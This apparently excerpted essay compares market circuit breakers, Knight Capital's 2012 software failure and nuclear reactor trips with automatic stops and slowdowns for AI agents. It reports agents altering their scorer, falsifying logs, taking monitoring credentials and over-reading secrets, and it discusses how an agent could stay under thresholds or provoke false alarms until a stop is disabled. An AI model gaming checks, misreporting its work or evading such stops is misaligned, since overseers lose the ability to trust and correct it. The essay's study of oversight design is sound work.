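On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. until it was down about 9%, then rebounded within minutes. Two US regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures.

Their joint report describes an investment firm that started an automated program at 2:32 to sell 75,000 "E-mini" futures worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised trading volume and made the program sell even faster.

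At 2:45:28 the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), chairman of the futures exchange operator CME. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

Nobody could have analysed the crash in five seconds. In the regulators' account, the pause helped because selling pressure eased and buyers had time to come in. With only one event, we can't rule out that the price would have turned anyway. The pause also covered only futures. About 14% of shares and similar securities fell more than 10% below their 2:40 price, some to a single cent, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of US exchanges and trading firms.

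The stock exchanges had their own market-wide stop, but its lowest threshold was a 10% fall. Even a fall that large wouldn't have halted trading, because the 10% threshold applied only until 2:30 p.m.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no effective stop when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

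Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. When Knight switched on the new software, the same setting activated abandoned code on the eighth server. That code had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's request was filled, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter. When the market opened, the server turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders. Within 45 minutes Knight had made over 4 million trades and built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, on which it lost more than $460 million.

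Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which then started making the same mistake.

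The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would probably have triggered almost immediately. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and neither check would have required anyone to understand the fault.

Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a system traded on leftover test data, but fixed only that problem. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it replaced its package server without addressing what the agents had been doing with it.

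### Choosing the threshold

US exchanges have repeatedly changed the falls that stop the whole stock market:

| From | Falls that stop trading | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 points on the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | The Dow fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987 |
| January 1997 | 350 or 550 points (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | The Dow had risen so far that 250 points was only about 3.9% |
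| April 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% | A fall of about 4.5% stopped trading in October 1997 |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% of the S&P 500 | The crash of May 2010 didn't reach 10% |

The first halt came in October 1997. Trading stopped for 30 minutes, but prices kept falling when it resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were too low, since the Dow had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945. A limit on an AI could go out of date in the same way, because a rate that alarms overseers of one generation of agents, such as a thousand actions an hour, might be routine for the next.

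Under the current rules, a fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Exchanges also pause individual shares whose prices leave a set band. A 7% fall stopped trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On 16 March the halt began one second after the market opened, sooner than any committee could have acted.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Its members run or trade on these exchanges, though, and nobody knows how prices would have moved on those days without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the hardest-hit shares. It concluded that the halts helped on balance.

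CME's staff still had to stop trading in related futures manually. They heard about each halt on a conference call, roughly a minute late, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. An automatic stop for AI could have the same weakness if it covered one company's machines but relied on a phone call to stop another's.

### The stop that China withdrew

China introduced a similar system on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in its main index, the CSI 300, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell past both limits on the first day. On 7 January it reached the 5% limit at 9:42 a.m. and the 7% limit within two minutes of trading resuming, so the market closed less than half an hour after it opened.

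The regulator suspended the system that night. SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that the regulator said the stop had a "magnet effect". Investors who expect the market to close after a 7% fall have a reason to sell at 6%, and their selling brings the closure nearer. China's levels were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two American levels, so it took only a small further fall for investors to lose the chance to sell that day.

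The regulator also said the stop wasn't the main cause of the fall. China's currency had just weakened sharply, and investors feared that large shareholders would sell when a ban on their sales expired. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to steady the market and made prices adjust to news later.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model how a magnet effect could arise in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Prices in their model become more volatile as the market nears a halt, which makes the halt more likely, and they report that market data support this. The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of the effect at the American 7% level. But three of the four halts at that level came within six minutes of opening, after bad news overnight, so investors had little time to rush to sell. Only the halt on 18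 March, after two hours of falling prices, is much of a test of the effect.

An agent that knows what will stop it could behave like these investors. As it nears a limit, it might hurry to finish whatever it values most. Overseers can reduce this danger by making the limit hard to predict or by blocking the most harmful actions before the agent nears the limit.

### Half an hour for reactor operators

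Nuclear engineers combine an automatic stop with time for people to think. If a sensor reading, such as the reactor's power, temperature or pressure, crosses a set limit, the protection system inserts control rods that stop the nuclear chain reaction. In many reactors electromagnets hold the rods up, so the rods also drop if the electricity fails. US design criteria require protection systems to start automatically, and to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if they lose electricity or become disconnected.

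In Britain, designers normally assume that automatic systems will keep a reactor safe for the first 30 minutes after a fault without any action by operators. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls this the "30-minute design assumption". The guidance also covers earlier actions by operators and departures from the assumption, so it isn't an absolute rule.

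Thirty minutes is not a worldwide standard either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered setting criteria for operators' actions but added no requirements, according to *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*. The NRC decided that better training, simulators, emergency procedures and plant-by-plant safety studies had dealt with the concern.

The British approach is to design the plant around how slowly people respond, so that they have enough time. AI developers could do the same. If a company's staff need 30 minutes to understand an alert, its automatic controls should be able to contain an agent for at least that long without human help.

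Stopping a reactor doesn't by itself make it safe, because the fuel keeps producing heat. In March 2011, three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. A tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and all three melted down.

### Would a pre-set stop work on an AI?

A good pre-set stop needs a trigger that a machine can measure and that the party being monitored can't influence. The stopped state also has to be safe, and false alarms have to be rare or minor enough for people to tolerate.

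A stop can be set to trigger when a test agent connects to the internet or takes an action too many times. Both can be detected, whereas no instrument can directly measure whether an AI is pursuing its own aims. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets. If the system storing them had cut off access after 20, the agents could not have read the other 936. These triggers catch only problems that someone has anticipated. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such rules still require human judgement, because people have to define the trigger and verify that it has been met.

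A company can pause a test with little harm, but it is much harder to find a safe stopped state for a system that people depend on. If an AI sets the doses of a hospital's drug pumps, turning everything off could kill patients, and so could leaving a wrong dose running. The stop might instead return each pump to the last dose a nurse approved and call a nurse to check it. An electricity grid has to match supply to demand continuously, so it would need simpler software or human operators ready to take over.

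These fallbacks work only if people keep them ready. The hospital needs enough nurses who can still set doses by hand, even if every pump stops at once. If hundreds of hospitals use the same AI, one stop could affect all of them, and a small hospital couldn't borrow staff from its neighbours. Overseers may therefore need to limit how many essential services use a single model before they can safely promise to stop it. They also need to practise. The MWCB Working Group recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one market-halt test a year.

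Engineers can reduce both false alarms and missed emergencies by using three sensors and triggering the stop when any two agree. If each sensor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm over some period and a 1% chance of missing a real emergency, both chances fall to about 0.03%. By contrast, requiring two officers to agree to a nuclear launch reduces only the chance of a wrongful launch, not the chance of failing to launch when ordered. The benefit of three sensors depends on their failing independently, so three copies of the same AI monitor might be little better than one.

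The most serious problem is that the party being watched can influence the trigger. The MWCB Working Group prefers a broad index partly because a temporary imbalance in a single traded product could trigger a false halt. Moving an index of 500 companies is much harder. An AI might have far more influence over its own trigger than traders have over such an index. In July, agents at OpenAI altered the scorer that graded them and falsified activity logs, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. The agents also obtained credentials for the monitoring tool. A stop that relies on an agent's own account is therefore unsafe. A separate system should measure what the agent does, on machines the agent can't change.

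An AI could still learn to stay below the threshold that triggers a stop. If the threshold is 100 copied files an hour, an agent could copy 99 an hour indefinitely. But copying 100,000 files would then take it 42 days, which removes most of its speed advantage and gives auditors time to notice. The limit has to apply to all agents combined, because 1,000 agents copying 99 files an hour each would finish in just over an hour. It also doesn't help against a single decisive action, such as deleting the only backup.

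An AI could also provoke false alarms until people disabled the stop. China's regulator withdrew its stock-market circuit breaker after it halted trading on two days, although the investors who triggered the halts weren't trying to get rid of it. An AI that tried this would draw attention to itself, and it would gain little if each alarm ended its run and people had to find the cause before restarting. The tactic would work best where stopping is expensive and the AI can make its alarms look like ordinary faults. Managers could still bypass the stop for a busy week, so any bypass should expire automatically.

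### Making the process slower

Overseers can also buy time before anything has gone wrong:

| Design | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Less can happen while overseers respond | One permitted action may be enough to cause disaster |
| Staged permissions | Dangerous actions stay out of reach until overseers have checked earlier work | An agent may behave well until it gets the permission it wants |
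| Expiry date | The agent stops if nobody renews its permission | People may renew it without checking |
| Waiting period | Overseers can cancel an irreversible action before it takes effect | It achieves nothing if nobody looks during the wait |

Rate limits are most valuable against problems that grow. An agent that starts as one copy and doubles every two hours has 4,096 copies after a day. If the cloud companies it uses let it start only ten new machines a day in total, it has at most 11 copies by then. Its growth is no longer exponential, so the *aT* limit on delayed corrections no longer applies. But the companies would have to recognise that the machines belong to the same agent, which could be hard if it used several stolen accounts.

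Staged permissions help only if each stage tests the dangerous part. Knight installed its new software on a few servers at a time, starting five days before the failure. But the trading programme the software was meant for didn't begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages gave Knight little chance to discover the fault. Similarly, an AI that has handled small payments well for a month has shown little about what it would do with access to the whole account.

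An agent with an expiry date stops by default if its overseers are slow to act. Normally an agent keeps running until someone stops it, so every delay gives it more time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, while only a fifth had a procedure for retiring old ones. They advise treating these figures as rough, and the survey was done for a company that sells control tools.

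A waiting period would have let the bank in the earlier example stop the payments in time. Its payments became final after 6 hours, but stopping them took 8 hours 10 minutes. If the bank had held each payment for 5 hours before sending it, staff would have had 11 hours. That would have been enough even when the agent disguised the payments. An accountant discovered the lie after 9 hours, and with a deputy on duty the remaining steps took another hour and a half, leaving 30 minutes.

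For these payments, a five-hour hold refutes premise 4, the claim that no available design removes the gap. The hold has to be outside the agent's control, and it makes suppliers wait longer for their money. The bank could delay fewer payments by holding only large ones and those to new accounts, as long as it also limited the total the agent could send in small amounts.

Some decisions should wait for a check to finish, however long it takes. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to quarantine, in which ships waited outside a harbour because checking them took longer than sailing there. A fixed wait is easier to plan around, but the action goes ahead even if the check is unfinished. For an action that could cause irreversible disaster, requiring explicit approval at the end of the wait is safer than treating silence as consent.

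Waiting can also do harm. An AI that blocks fraudulent payments or isolates a hacked computer would be nearly useless if it had to wait five hours. Overseers could let it take easily reversible protective steps immediately and make it wait before doing anything permanent.

Competition makes these designs harder to adopt where they would slow a company's main work. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops on training and releasing models should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed up, so that the first to agree don't fall behind the rest. But a company doesn't need its rivals' agreement to delay its agents' payments or limit how many secrets they can read.
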